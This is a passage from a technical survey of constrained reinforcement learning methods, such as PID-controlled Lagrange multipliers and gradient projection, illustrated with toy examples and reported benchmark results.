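I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max( 0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C) )

The integral term, with K_I, is the old rule. The proportional term, with K_P, responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term, with K_D, responds to a rising cost even when the policy is within budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the integral term contributes 1, K_P and K_D are both 0.1, and the cost has just risen from 15 to 22. Then λ = 1 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the penalty increases before the cost exceeds the budget. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never impedes the decrease.

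In the speed example, a proportional term with strength k changes the equation to

s² + (5 + 16k)s + 16r = 0

The extra 16k from the proportional term only adds friction. With k = 0.25, the friction is 9 and the oscillation threshold rises from 0.39 to 81/64, or about 1.27. With r = 1, the cost peaks at 6.9 instead of 8.6, then settles without dipping below the budget. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term applies a penalty only while the cost exceeds the budget. Alone, a proportional term of 0.25 would leave the robot at a speed of 2.71 and a cost of 7.4.

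Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that, in general, the friction comes from the curvature of the penalised objective, and Stooke and colleagues extend their analysis. In the speed example the curvature is 2 + 2λ = 5. In the cos/sin problem from the previous section it is about −1.15 at the right answer, π/6, so an ordinary multiplier spirals away from that point. A proportional term adds 0.75k to the curvature there, which makes the point stable once k exceeds about 1.54, so feedback can solve this problem even though no fixed weight can.

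Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym, whose robots range from a simple point to the 12-jointed Doggo. On DoggoButton1, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. On DoggoGoal2, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. With integral control alone, a larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, as in the table above, but the return fell. With a proportional term, most oscillations fell to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I up to about 0.1.

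They also looked at why a fast multiplier hurts the return. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, the share of the update that goes to the cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes, so the policy spent many updates learning almost nothing about its task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady, and the policy could learn from rewards at every update.

Safety during training was measured as the total amount by which successive policies exceeded the cost limit. The proportional term reduced this total, averaged over four runs per setting, in all four environments tested whenever K_I was below 0.1, so K_I no longer needs careful tuning. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot on DoggoButton1 and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit.

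Their last addition multiplies the cost gradient by ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖ to give it the same length as the reward gradient, so the right λ is close to 1 whatever the reward scale. On PointGoal1, they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The learning curves were nearly identical with this correction, but training went very differently at the three scales without it.

The speed example suggests that this correction could cause oscillation. At λ = 1, the reward and cost terms cancel for every speed between 0 and 5, as they do when each gradient is divided by its own length. This removes the friction of 5, so an integral-only multiplier would oscillate forever. A proportional term, which Stooke and colleagues used in this experiment, restores the friction. A network with many weights would probably keep some friction anyway because its two gradients rarely line up.

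### Augmented Lagrangians

An older way to add friction is to put a quadratic term in the objective. Hestenes and Powell proposed this independently in 1969. For a budget that is an upper limit, the augmented Lagrangian is

J_R − ( max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d))² − λ² ) / (2ρ)

where ρ is the strength of the quadratic term. Its gradient is

g_r − max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d)) · g_c

The policy therefore trains as if the penalty weight were λ plus ρ times the excess. The added amount is the proportional term of the PID rule with k = ρ. In the speed example, ρ = 0.25 again raises the friction from 5 to 9. The max makes no difference near θ = 2, because the weight there is close to 1.5.

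PID control changes only the rule that sets λ and leaves the policy's loss unchanged. An augmented method changes the loss itself, so the penalty weight can respond as the policy changes over many gradient steps on one batch. APPO (augmented proximal policy optimization; Dai et al., 2023) adds a quadratic term to the PPO-Lagrangian loss to damp the oscillations.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic term to individual actions. The policy is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. Unlike a single normal distribution, it can give high probability to several very different actions. The gradient of the Lagrangian guides each step. Early in training, the critics are inaccurate and this gradient is erratic, so a plain Lagrangian can lead to bad actions.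 The quadratic term adds positive curvature near the budget and smooths the guidance.

Cheng and colleagues state that, at the best λ, the quadratic term leaves the optimal distribution of actions unchanged. That is doubtful for a term applied to each action, because it is zero only for actions whose predicted cost exactly equals the budget. For example, the fast and slow routes from the background section have costs of 6 and 2, and the budget is 4. Choosing between them by coin toss is within budget on average, but for a small ρ each route incurs a quadratic penalty of 2ρ, while a route with a cost of exactly 4 incurs none. A quadratic term on the average cost doesn't have this side effect.

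### Predicting the effect of λ

PID control reacts to present and past costs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, choose λ by looking ahead, as a chess program does. Their algorithm simulates the next 20 policy updates and searches for the 20 multipliers that minimise

Σ ( excess cost² + 0.0001·λ² )

It uses the first of these multipliers for one real update and then repeats the whole search. Engineers call this model predictive control. The small λ² term discourages needlessly large penalties.

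The method was tested on two textbook problems. One was to steer a moving point while keeping its position between 1 and 5, and the other was to balance a pole on a cart that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The measure of safety was the share of starting states from which the point or cart never went more than 0.1 beyond its limits in 200 steps. On the first problem, the final share was up to 7.2% larger than with PID control, at a similar average reward. After about 4,000 updates, it was close to the theoretical maximum.

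Both problems have known equations of motion and at most four state variables, so predicting 20 updates is feasible. For a large network trained on sampled episodes, each prediction would need gradients for policies that have never been run. The comparison also used only one set of PID gains, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### ADRC-Lagrangian

The January 2026 method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues uses ideas from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique for controlling machines whose dynamics are poorly known. It makes two changes to PID control.

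The first is a moving target. PID control compares the cost with the final budget from the first batch, when the policy is usually far over it, and this can drive λ up sharply. ADRC-Lagrangian starts the target at the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the budget. If the cost starts at 60 and is neither rising nor falling, the target after t updates is

25 + 35(1 + c_r·t)·e^(−c_r·t)

With c_r = 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50, so the method allows some early violations to avoid overcorrecting.

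The second change is an observer, a calculation that estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than λ, such as new behaviour the policy has learned. The multiplier then compensates for the estimated change. The resulting rule is PID control around the moving target, with all three gains depending on the observer's speed, ω. The algorithm recalculates the minimum safe ω during training from how abruptly recent costs have changed, so designers don't have to tune it by hand.

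The table shows results for PPO with a budget of 25, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the share of training episodes that were over budget and the average cost during training.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% / 84.1 | 85.1% / 69.0 | 50.2% / 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% / 33.5 | 52.8% / 31.2 | 21.4% / 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% / 54.2 | 72.3% / 49.0 | 47.1% / 30.1 |
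| RacecarPush | 57.9% / 35.5 | 70.8% / 49.7 | 47.3% / 29.4 |

ADRC did best on all four tasks, though on three of them it still exceeded the safety limit on average during training. PID control did worse than the plain multiplier on RacecarPush, so PID's advantage in Safety Gym doesn't hold for every task and set of gains.

The paper's headline reductions are larger, at up to 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. They match a single comparison with PID control, for PPO on RacecarGoal with one gain set to 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1. An appendix table gives different results for that setting, which would make the reductions 70%, 82% and 58%, and lists the original figures under another algorithm and task. With the usual gains and five runs, the reductions on RacecarGoal were 35%, 55% and 39%.

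The benefit also depends on the base algorithm. On RacecarGoal with the off-policy algorithm TD3, the share of episodes over budget fell only from 73.3% with PID to 71.2% with ADRC. Greater safety sometimes reduced the reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ADRC combined with TRPO (the predecessor of PPO) cut violations from 39.3% to 0.9%, but the average reward fell by a quarter.

### Structural dual adaptation

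Apart from predictive Lagrangian optimisation, the rules so far carry λ or a running total over from one batch to the next. Structural dual adaptation, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, calculates λ afresh from each batch. For a fixed policy, minimising the Lagrangian over λ gives an all-or-nothing answer, 0 if the policy is under budget and the cap if it is over. Yu and colleagues replace this jump with a smooth response by choosing the λ that minimises

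τ·log( average of e^((R − λC)/τ) ) + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the return and cost of each episode in the batch, τ controls how strongly the best episodes dominate and β controls how strongly λ responds. Between zero and the cap, the solution satisfies

λ = β( J_C + m − d )

where m is another average of the episode costs, with more weight on episodes that have a high return after the penalty. With τ = 1, an episode that scores 5 higher counts about 148 times as much. If the most rewarding episodes are also the most dangerous, m is high and λ rises, which makes sense because training is about to reinforce those episodes.

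The penalty starts well before the cost reaches the budget d. If every episode has the same cost C, then m = C and λ = β(2C − d). With d = 25 and β = 0.1, λ rises above zero when the cost passes 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the budget. A 15-step search finds λ, and on Ant the whole method added about 1.5% to the computing time.

The rule keeps no running total, so the cost doesn't necessarily end exactly at the budget. In the speed example, the cost settles at 6.7 with β = 0.1, at 4 with β = 0.375 and at about 3 with β = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that the result is optimal if β equals the best multiplier divided by m, here 1.5/4 = 0.375. Choosing β is therefore partly the same problem as choosing a fixed weight. The choice mattered less in one of their robot experiments, where six settings of β from 0.1 upwards all ended within a budget of 25, with returns between 3,086 and 3,200.

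On HASARD, the set of Doom tasks, structural dual adaptation met the budget in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, and in each it had the highest reward of the methods within budget. On the easiest version of Armament Burden, where the budget was 50, it scored 19.46 at a cost of 12.80, while PPO with a PID multiplier scored 8.99 at a cost of 49.79. The comparison makes PID control look worse than it was, though, because PID exceeded the budget in nine of the 18 cases but never by more than 5%. On the easiest version of Volcanic Venture, PID scored slightly higher than structural dual adaptation (45.23 versus 44.49) at a cost of 50.53. The results for the older methods also came from archived runs.

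The method scored higher than human players in six of the 18 cases while staying within the budget. The human scores are averages over only 10 episodes.

The clearest evidence about the multiplier itself comes from two walking tasks with a speed limit:

| Task | Rule | Average change in λ per update | Updates with cost over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Plain multiplier | 0.0075 | 38.7% |
| Ant | Structural dual adaptation | 0.0865 | 6.7% |
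| Walker2d | Plain multiplier | 0.0115 | 41.7% |
| Walker2d | Structural dual adaptation | 0.1154 | 13.0% |

The new multiplier changed about 10 times as much per update but allowed far fewer violations. On Ant, the final return was almost the same (3,200 versus 3,206). A fast multiplier can therefore work well if it responds smoothly, although the two-timescale proofs might suggest otherwise.

Early penalties explain only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also tested a rule that starts penalising at half the budget but doesn't use the batch's average cost. On Ant, 24.8% of its updates were over budget, compared with 6.7% for the full method. They didn't report this measurement for PID control. Independent comparisons of the update rules deserve more weight, because the inventors of each rule ran all of these experiments.

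### What the convergence proofs cover

Many guarantees for multiplier methods apply to the average over training, not to the final policy. If training alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 8, the average cost is 4, which meets a budget of 4. But an engineer normally installs one network, often the last one, and that may be the policy with a cost of 8. Choosing a saved policy at random for each episode would meet the budget on average, but it would use the dangerous policy about half the time. Yu and colleagues cite papers by Ding and co-workers (2023) and Montenegro and co-workers (2024) that prove that the last policy converges.

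The newer update rules come with guarantees of very different strength:

| Method | What the analysis assumes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | Exact gradients and positive friction | The policy and λ settle at the budget |
| Predictive Lagrangian optimisation | A single-peaked return and a bowl-shaped cost, both strongly curved | An ideal choice of λ solves the constrained problem |
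| ADRC-Lagrangian | A simplified model of how the cost responds to λ | The cost stays close to its target |
| Structural dual adaptation | A look-up table as the policy, with a bonus for randomness | The last policy and λ converge |

None of these results covers a neural network trained on sampled episodes. For networks, the evidence is experimental.

The proof for structural dual adaptation also requires the feedback between policy and multiplier to be weak. The product of two sensitivities, how much the best policy changes when λ changes and how much λ changes when the policy does, must be below 1. This is a demanding condition, as a similar calculation for the speed example shows. At the budget, raising λ by 0.1 lowers the best speed by about 0.08. With β = 0.375, the value that meets the budget exactly, raising the speed by 0.1 raises λ by 0.3. The product is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the policy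 adapts fully between updates of λ, each round therefore makes the error 2.4 times as large, and the robot alternates between too fast and too slow. If the policy takes only a small step each time, the speed does settle at 2, but the theorem doesn't apply because the product is still above 1.

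## When the reward and safety gradients conflict

A Lagrange multiplier responds to measured costs, so it may take many batches to reach a useful value. The reward gradient g_r and the cost gradient g_c are available at every update, and several methods use them to choose the update direction without a multiplier. The choice of direction matters most when g_r and g_c have a positive inner product, because a small step along g_r then raises the cost as well as the reward.

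### One conflict in two dimensions

Take a network with two weights and suppose that, at their current values,

g_r = (3, 4), g_c = (1, 0)

A small step along a direction v changes the return by about α(g_r · v) and the cost by about α(g_c · v), where α is the learning rate. The gradients conflict here because g_r · g_c = 3, which means a small step along g_r raises the cost as well as the return. The cost depends only on the first weight, while the return depends on both, so a good update would mostly change the second weight.

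The gradient of the weighted sum is g_r − λg_c = (3 − λ, 4). Moving in this direction changes the cost at a rate of 3 − λ and the return at a rate of 25 − 3λ.

| λ | Update | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | +25 | +3 |
| 1 | (2, 4) | +22 | +2 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | +16 | 0 |
| 5 | (−2, 4) | +10 | −2 |
| 10 | (−7, 4) | −5 | −7 |

The cost falls only if λ exceeds 3, and the return rises only if λ is below 25/3 (about 8.3). *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) derives the corresponding range for any pair of conflicting gradients. The range changes during training, so a fixed weight that improves both objectives early on may later harm one of them.

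A simple way to stop the cost from rising is to remove the part of g_r that lies along g_c:

g_r⊥ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

This projection keeps the cost constant to first order, but a finite step can still change the cost because the cost gradient changes along the step.

Here g_c is the direction that raises cost, and the angle between g_r and g_c is 53°. The two gradients conflict because this angle is below 90°. Many authors instead write g_c for the direction that lowers cost, which makes the angle 127°, and they define a conflict as an angle above 90°.

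### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses either the reward gradient or a cost gradient at each step, never a combination. After each batch, the algorithm compares the estimated cost with the budget plus a small tolerance. If the cost is within that limit, the algorithm takes an ordinary step on the reward. Otherwise it takes a step to lower the cost. With several costs, it may choose any one that is over its limit. The cost-lowering steps stop as soon as the estimated costs are back within their limits, whereas a large multiplier takes time to come down.

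In the two-weight example, a reward step raises the cost by 3α and a cost step lowers it by α, so three cost steps cancel the increase from one reward step. If the gradients stay the same, the four steps add up to (3, 4) + 3(−1, 0) = (0, 4), which is the projected direction. Switching therefore takes four steps to reach the point that projection reaches in one.

The zigzag may never die out. In the speed example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no tolerance, the robot first exceeds the budget of 4 with a cost of 5.95. The next five costs are 3.81, 6.56, 4.20, 2.69 and 5.34. The cost never settles, but it stays between about 2.6 and 6.8. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 narrows the range to 3.8–4.2 but slows learning.

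Xu and colleagues deal with this in their proof by drawing the final policy at random from those that were within the tolerance. For policies stored as look-up tables, they prove that the expected shortfall in return and the expected excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Halving both therefore takes four times as many updates. A two-layer network adds a further error, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

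CRPO was tested on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two costs. Under CRPO, the costs followed their limits almost exactly. A multiplier method with a tuned step size also ended within the limits, but during training it tended to penalise the costs too much or too little.

### Projecting both gradients

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise CRPO for moving back and forth between the two objectives near the limit. Their method, PCRPO, uses both gradients there. If they conflict, it removes from each desired direction the part that opposes the other:

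- **Reward direction:** g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c = (0, 4)
- **Cost-lowering direction:** −g_c + (g_r · g_c / ‖g_r‖²) g_r = (−1, 0) + 0.12(3, 4) = (−0.64, 0.48)

A step along (0, 4) raises the return without changing the cost, and a step along (−0.64, 0.48) lowers the cost without changing the return. PCRPO averages these two vectors to get (−0.32, 2.24), which raises the return at a rate of 8 and lowers the cost at a rate of 0.32. If the gradients do not conflict, PCRPO averages g_r and −g_c as they are.

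If only the cost-lowering direction is projected here, the update is the average of (3, 4) and (−0.64, 0.48), which is (1.18, 2.24) and still raises the cost. Gu and colleagues tested a one-sided version on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, and it did worse than PCRPO on both reward and safety.

PCRPO uses the combined update only within a slack band around the budget d, from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, where h⁻ ≤ 0 ≤ h⁺.

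| Measured cost | Update |
|---|---|
| Above the band | −g_c only |
| Inside the band | Average of the two directions, projected if they conflict |
| Below the band | g_r only |

The designer also has to choose the band's width for each task. Gu and colleagues used a band from 35 to 45 for a simulated walking robot with a budget of 40, and a band from 900 to 1,500 for the humanoid, whose budget was 1,200. A designer can also narrow the band during training. When Gu and colleagues started with a band of 20 on either side of the walker's budget and gradually shrank it to zero, the cost converged to the limit and the return stayed good.

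Every positive combination of the two projected directions points the same way as g_r − λg_c for some penalty weight λ between 3 and 25/3. PCRPO averages the two directions, which gives λ ≈ 3.6. Projection therefore amounts to choosing the penalty weight from the gradients at each update.

PCRPO's update direction depends on the units of cost. If a designer multiplies every cost by 10, g_c becomes (10, 0) and the average becomes (−3.2, 4.4), which puts far more emphasis on safety. Hao and colleagues' method, CCPO, removes this dependence by giving the longer gradient a smaller weight. In the original example this gives (−0.53, 1.07), which corresponds to λ = 5, the ratio of the gradients' lengths. Subtracting the normalized gradients, g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_c/‖g_c‖, gives the same direction.

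The two methods have different guarantees. PCRPO's theorem covers the sum of the two objectives, which can improve while one of them gets worse. Hao and colleagues prove that every update under conflict improves both objectives, provided that the gradients are exact and do not point in exactly opposite directions, and that the step is small enough. CCPO lowers a learned measure of future risk instead of keeping a cost within a budget. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, it stayed safe from every starting state tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average.

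In both methods, the projected gradients shrink as the two desired directions become opposite. Each has sin ψ times its original length, where ψ is the angle between g_r and −g_c. That is 80% at 127°, 17% at 170° and zero at 180°. CCPO avoids stalling by switching to pure risk reduction when sin ψ is very small.

### Using the angle to decide how much data to collect

In *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024) keep PCRPO's three kinds of update and also use the angle between the reward and safety gradients to set the next batch size. Their algorithm, ESPO, collects more steps than usual if the gradients conflict and fewer if they do not.

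In the two-weight example, the directions that improve both objectives span 53°, the same as the angle between g_r and g_c. If that angle were 10°, those directions would span only 10°, and a small error in either gradient could put the update outside them. A larger batch could help by making such errors smaller.

| Task | Steps used by ESPO | Steps used by the methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.7 million | 8 million |
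| Walker | 6.2 million | 8 million |
| Humanoid standing up | 5.1 million | 8 million |
| Hopper, with a speed limit | 7.3 million | 10 million |
| Ant, with a speed limit | 7.6 million | 10 million |

The average saving was 29% on the first three tasks, compared with CRPO and PCRPO, and 25% on the other two, compared with PPO-Lagrangian and two similar methods. Training time fell by 21–38%. Gu and colleagues report that ESPO also had better returns than the older methods and stayed within its limits.

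Of the updates counted, 99.4% of ESPO's and 35.6% of CRPO's optimized the reward. The ESPO figure includes updates that also optimized the cost. The CRPO figure agrees with the zigzag calculation, in which only one CRPO update in four improves the return.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from the angle. ESPO also uses smaller batches whenever it follows only one gradient, while the older methods kept their full batch size in these comparisons. Using smaller batches throughout might have saved some of the same data.

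Li and colleagues apply the same geometry to exploratory actions in COX-Q. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses it to diagnose trust-region methods and reports that most Constrained Policy Optimization updates were at an angle of about 90° or more to the reward gradient.

### What the angle leaves out

The speed example has only one weight, so g_r and −g_c point in opposite directions at every speed between 0 and 5. Suppose PCRPO has a slack band from 3 to 5 around the budget of 4. Starting from a standstill with a learning rate of 0.1, the speed rises to 1 and then 1.8, where the cost is 3.24. This is inside the band and both projections are zero, so training stops with a return of 14.76 instead of 16. Starting from a speed of 5, the cost steps slow the robot to 2.05, where training also stops, with a cost of 4.19, which is over budget.

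A real network's return and cost gradients are rarely exactly parallel, but they line up wherever no small change can raise the return without raising the cost. Such points can exist at many cost levels, and the angle between the gradients is the same at all of them. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that two policies with similar gradient directions can have very different amounts of budget left.

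One remedy is to let the measured cost set the balance between the gradients. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, criticise PCRPO for using the same proportions throughout the slack band. They give the cost-lowering direction a weight of

w_c = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(J_C − m)))

and the reward direction a weight of 1 − w_c. The midpoint m lies somewhat below the budget, and k determines how sharply the weight changes. Under conflict, KFCPO projects only the cost-lowering direction. In the two-weight example, w_c = 0.5 gives (1.18, 2.24), which raises the cost, and w_c = 0.9 gives (−0.28, 0.83), which lowers it. The update therefore spends the budget while there is plenty left and starts to save it near the limit.

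Lim and Yoo tested KFCPO on four navigation tasks with three runs each. With a point robot heading for a goal, its return was 50.2% higher than the best comparable method that stayed within the safety limit. With a car, its return was 10.3% higher than the next best method's, and its safety cost was 16.07 against 22.29. On the two button-pressing tasks, only KFCPO stayed within the limit, though every method had low returns. KFCPO also uses a different optimiser and undoes any update that changes the policy too much, so these results do not isolate the effect of the weights.

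### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

Fan and colleagues (August 2026) start from a theorem that applies when there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy meets the cost budget d, and every policy that maximises the return without regard to cost exceeds that budget. Under these conditions, every best policy within the budget has a cost of exactly d.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best permitted policy has a return of 14 and a cost of 3, with a budget of 4, and the best unconstrained policy has a return of 25 and a cost of 25. As in the proof that the duality gap is zero, a single policy can achieve any weighted average of these two policies' returns and costs. Giving the unconstrained policy a weight of 1/22 yields a cost of 3 + 22/22 = 4 and a return of 14 + 11/22 = 14.5. The resulting policy meets the budget and has a higher return, so the first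 policy was not the best.

The theorem covers all possible policies, including randomised ones. A neural network may be unable to represent the mixture, and then its best permitted weights might leave some budget unused. Fan and colleagues extend the result only to networks that can match the best permitted return.

When the reward and safety gradients conflict, they can also be used to estimate how much return the unused safety budget could add. Each extra unit of safety cost can raise return by about g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖² units, which is 3 in the two-weight example. The estimate holds only for small changes to the weights.

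### Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), adds a correction to the projected reward gradient:

v = g_r⊥ − ηδ g_c/‖g_c‖, δ = J_C − d

The term g_r⊥ improves the return while holding the cost level. The correction moves the cost towards the budget from either side, and η sets its strength. With η = 0.5, the two-weight example gives:

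| Cost relative to budget, δ | Update | Change in return | Change in cost | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 under | (1, 4) | +19 | +1 | 2 |
| Exactly on budget | (0, 4) | +16 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 over | (−1, 4) | +13 | −1 | 4 |

The gradients are identical in all three rows, so a rule based on the angle alone would treat them alike. BSPG is equivalent to a weighted sum with

λ = g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖² + ηδ/‖g_c‖

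The ηδ/‖g_c‖ term acts like the proportional term of a PID multiplier. The rest is the weight that would keep the cost constant, which BSPG calculates from the current gradients instead of accumulating over many batches. In the speed example, the correction would keep raising the speed until it reached 2, so BSPG would not stall at 1.8.

For exact gradients, Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the budget. Over T updates with a suitable fixed step size, the average squared distance from the budget is at most proportional to 1/√T. If the weights converge, no small change that keeps the cost at d can improve the return to first order. The proof makes three assumptions:

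- The gradients are bounded and change smoothly.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The cost gradient never gets shorter than some positive minimum.

The assumption about the cost gradient is restrictive. A policy that never incurs cost has the lowest possible J_C, so its cost gradient is normally zero, as it is for the robot at a standstill. The proof also doesn't cover the version Fan and colleagues ran, which adds the method to PPO, rescales both gradients to roughly unit length, and estimates δ partly from a cost critic.

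BSPG treats the budget as a target, which is a mistake if the best policy's cost is below the budget. Suppose the budget in the speed example were 36. The best speed would still be 5, with a cost of 25 and a return of 25. BSPG would raise the speed to 6, where the cost is 36 and the return is 24. The theorem excludes this case, but an engineer may not know beforehand whether the budget will bind. Even when it does bind, noisy estimates will sometimes push the cost over the budget, because BSPG leaves no margin below it.

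The experiments cover one task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a simulated point robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. BSPG had a higher return than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost close to the limit, while the other two stayed well below it. This fits the idea that CRPO and ESPO gave up return by staying further below the limit than they had to. Fan and colleagues did not compare BSPG with a PID multiplier, which also aims to keep cost at the limit, and they do not claim that the ranking would hold on other tasks.

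### Alternating imitation and projection

Another way to keep a task gradient and a safety gradient from cancelling is to apply them in turn. CRPO does this according to the measured cost. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, instead follow every task step with a block of safety steps. Their October 2026 study uses imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions, so the task loss is the squared difference between the two. The method also needs a safety filter that can find the nearest safe action to any proposed action. Each round of training has three stages:

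1. Take one gradient step towards the expert's actions.
2. Ask the filter for the safe action nearest to each of the network's actions.
3. Take several gradient steps towards those safe actions, ideally consulting the filter again before each one.

The usual alternative adds a penalty to the imitation loss, proportional to the squared distance between the network's action and the nearest safe action. The gradient of this penalty is zero at the edge of the safe set, so it cannot stop the imitation loss from moving the action past the edge. Suppose the expert chooses a speed of 5 and the highest safe speed is 2. Minimising (a − 5)² + λ max(0, a − 2)² gives a speed of 3.5 for λ = 1, 2.27 for λ = 10 and 2.03 for λ = 100. The speed stays above 2 for every finite λ, and large values of λ require a smaller learning rate.

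Suppose each imitation step moves the speed a tenth of the way to 5 and each safety step halves the excess over 2. With one safety step per round, the speed settles at 2.27. With four it settles at 2.02, and with eight at 2.001. Extra safety steps reduce the excess geometrically without changing the size of the imitation step.

The racing experiment used a simulated car on an L-shaped track. Cao and Borrelli collected data with DAgger, a method in which the learner gradually takes over the driving and the expert labels the situations it encounters. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track limits or turned more than 90° away from the track's direction. No filter was active during the final tests.

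| Training method | Violating episodes | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of a filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Penalty, weight 10, same number of filter calls as interleaving | 5.7% | 5.192 |
| Interleaved, one safety step | 11.7% | 5.142 |
| Interleaved, up to eight steps, fixed safe actions | 6.1% | 5.142 |
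| Interleaved, up to eight steps, updated safe actions | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Violations fell from 15% to 1%, about a sixth of the rate with the best penalty weight, and lap times hardly changed. Both the number of safety steps and the repeated use of the filter affected the result. The interleaved method has a safety weight, which scales its safety steps. Violations occurred in 1.2% of episodes at weights of 10 and 100, but in 12.7% at weights of 1 or less, compared with 9.1% for the penalty method. Interleaving therefore helps only if the safety steps are large enough.

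Cao and Borrelli's theory treats each block of safety steps as an approximate projection onto the safe set. This assumes that a safety step moves the network's actions mostly straight towards the safe ones, which was not true in the racing experiment. The filter changed the action in only 6–7.5% of the states used for safety steps. Because all states share the same network weights, 88–95% of each block's effect, measured by squared change in the actions, fell on states that needed no correction.

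The improvement came through the training data instead. A safer learner drives into different situations, and the expert's actions there make better examples. To test this, Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by imitation alone on data saved from earlier runs. Networks trained on data from an interleaved run had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for data from an imitation-only run. They didn't repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so the result doesn't fully explain why interleaving did better than a penalty.

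The theory fits better on a simpler problem, in which a network plans the motion of a point that must stay within position and force limits. The unconstrained plan broke a limit in about 70% of the training states, so most corrections were useful. With interleaving, at most 1% of test episodes broke a limit at any of three settings. With a penalty, that share fell from 49% to 1% as the weight rose from 10 to 1,000. The guarantee still covers only the states in the training data, and Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a run-time filter as a fallback.

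## Limiting violations while the network is still learning

A policy can finish training within its budget even though many earlier versions of it were far over. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, compared ten safe-training methods on tasks that included HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, with a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) ended with almost the same cost per episode, 23.2 and 23.1. To compare what happened before that, Milosevic and colleagues used the same kind of measure as Stooke and colleagues, the total amount by which successive policies π_k exceeded the budget:

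total excess = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

The total excess was 3,340 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1,142 for CPO. Policies under the budget contribute zero, so they don't offset policies that exceed it. The total counts each policy once, although training runs each policy for a whole batch of episodes. With 20 episodes per batch, a total of 3,340 would mean about 67,000 units of cost over the budget.

The total excess matters when a network learns on a real machine, because the excess may consist of collisions or falls. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a factory robot arm that could damage itself or injure people nearby while learning to assemble a product. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, and Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, accept that free exploration may be fine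 there. An engineer who trains entirely in simulation can ignore the total excess and judge a method by its final policy.

### Why the excess builds up

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the budget. In the speed example, with a learning rate of 0.1 for both λ and the policy, λ is still zero when the cost first passes 4, and the robot is still accelerating. Seven policies in a row exceed the budget, by about 17 in total.

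The right multiplier can also change suddenly when the policy learns something new. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle wider than its safe area. With a multiplier method, a small penalty was enough to keep the robot roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its violations rose sharply.

Exploration itself adds cost. If the delivery robot's speed varies randomly around θ with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average cost is θ² + 0.25, so a mean speed of 2 is over budget. In off-policy methods, as Li and colleagues point out in their work on COX-Q, the policy that collects the data may also differ from the one being trained. Keeping the trained policy within budget then doesn't limit the cost of collecting data. The cost critic's early underestimates push costs further over budget.

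### Constrained Policy Optimization

Each CPO update looks for a change x in the network's weights:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost J_C and the gradients g_r and g_c.
2. Treat return and cost as linear near the current weights, so that x changes the return by g_r · x and the cost by g_c · x.
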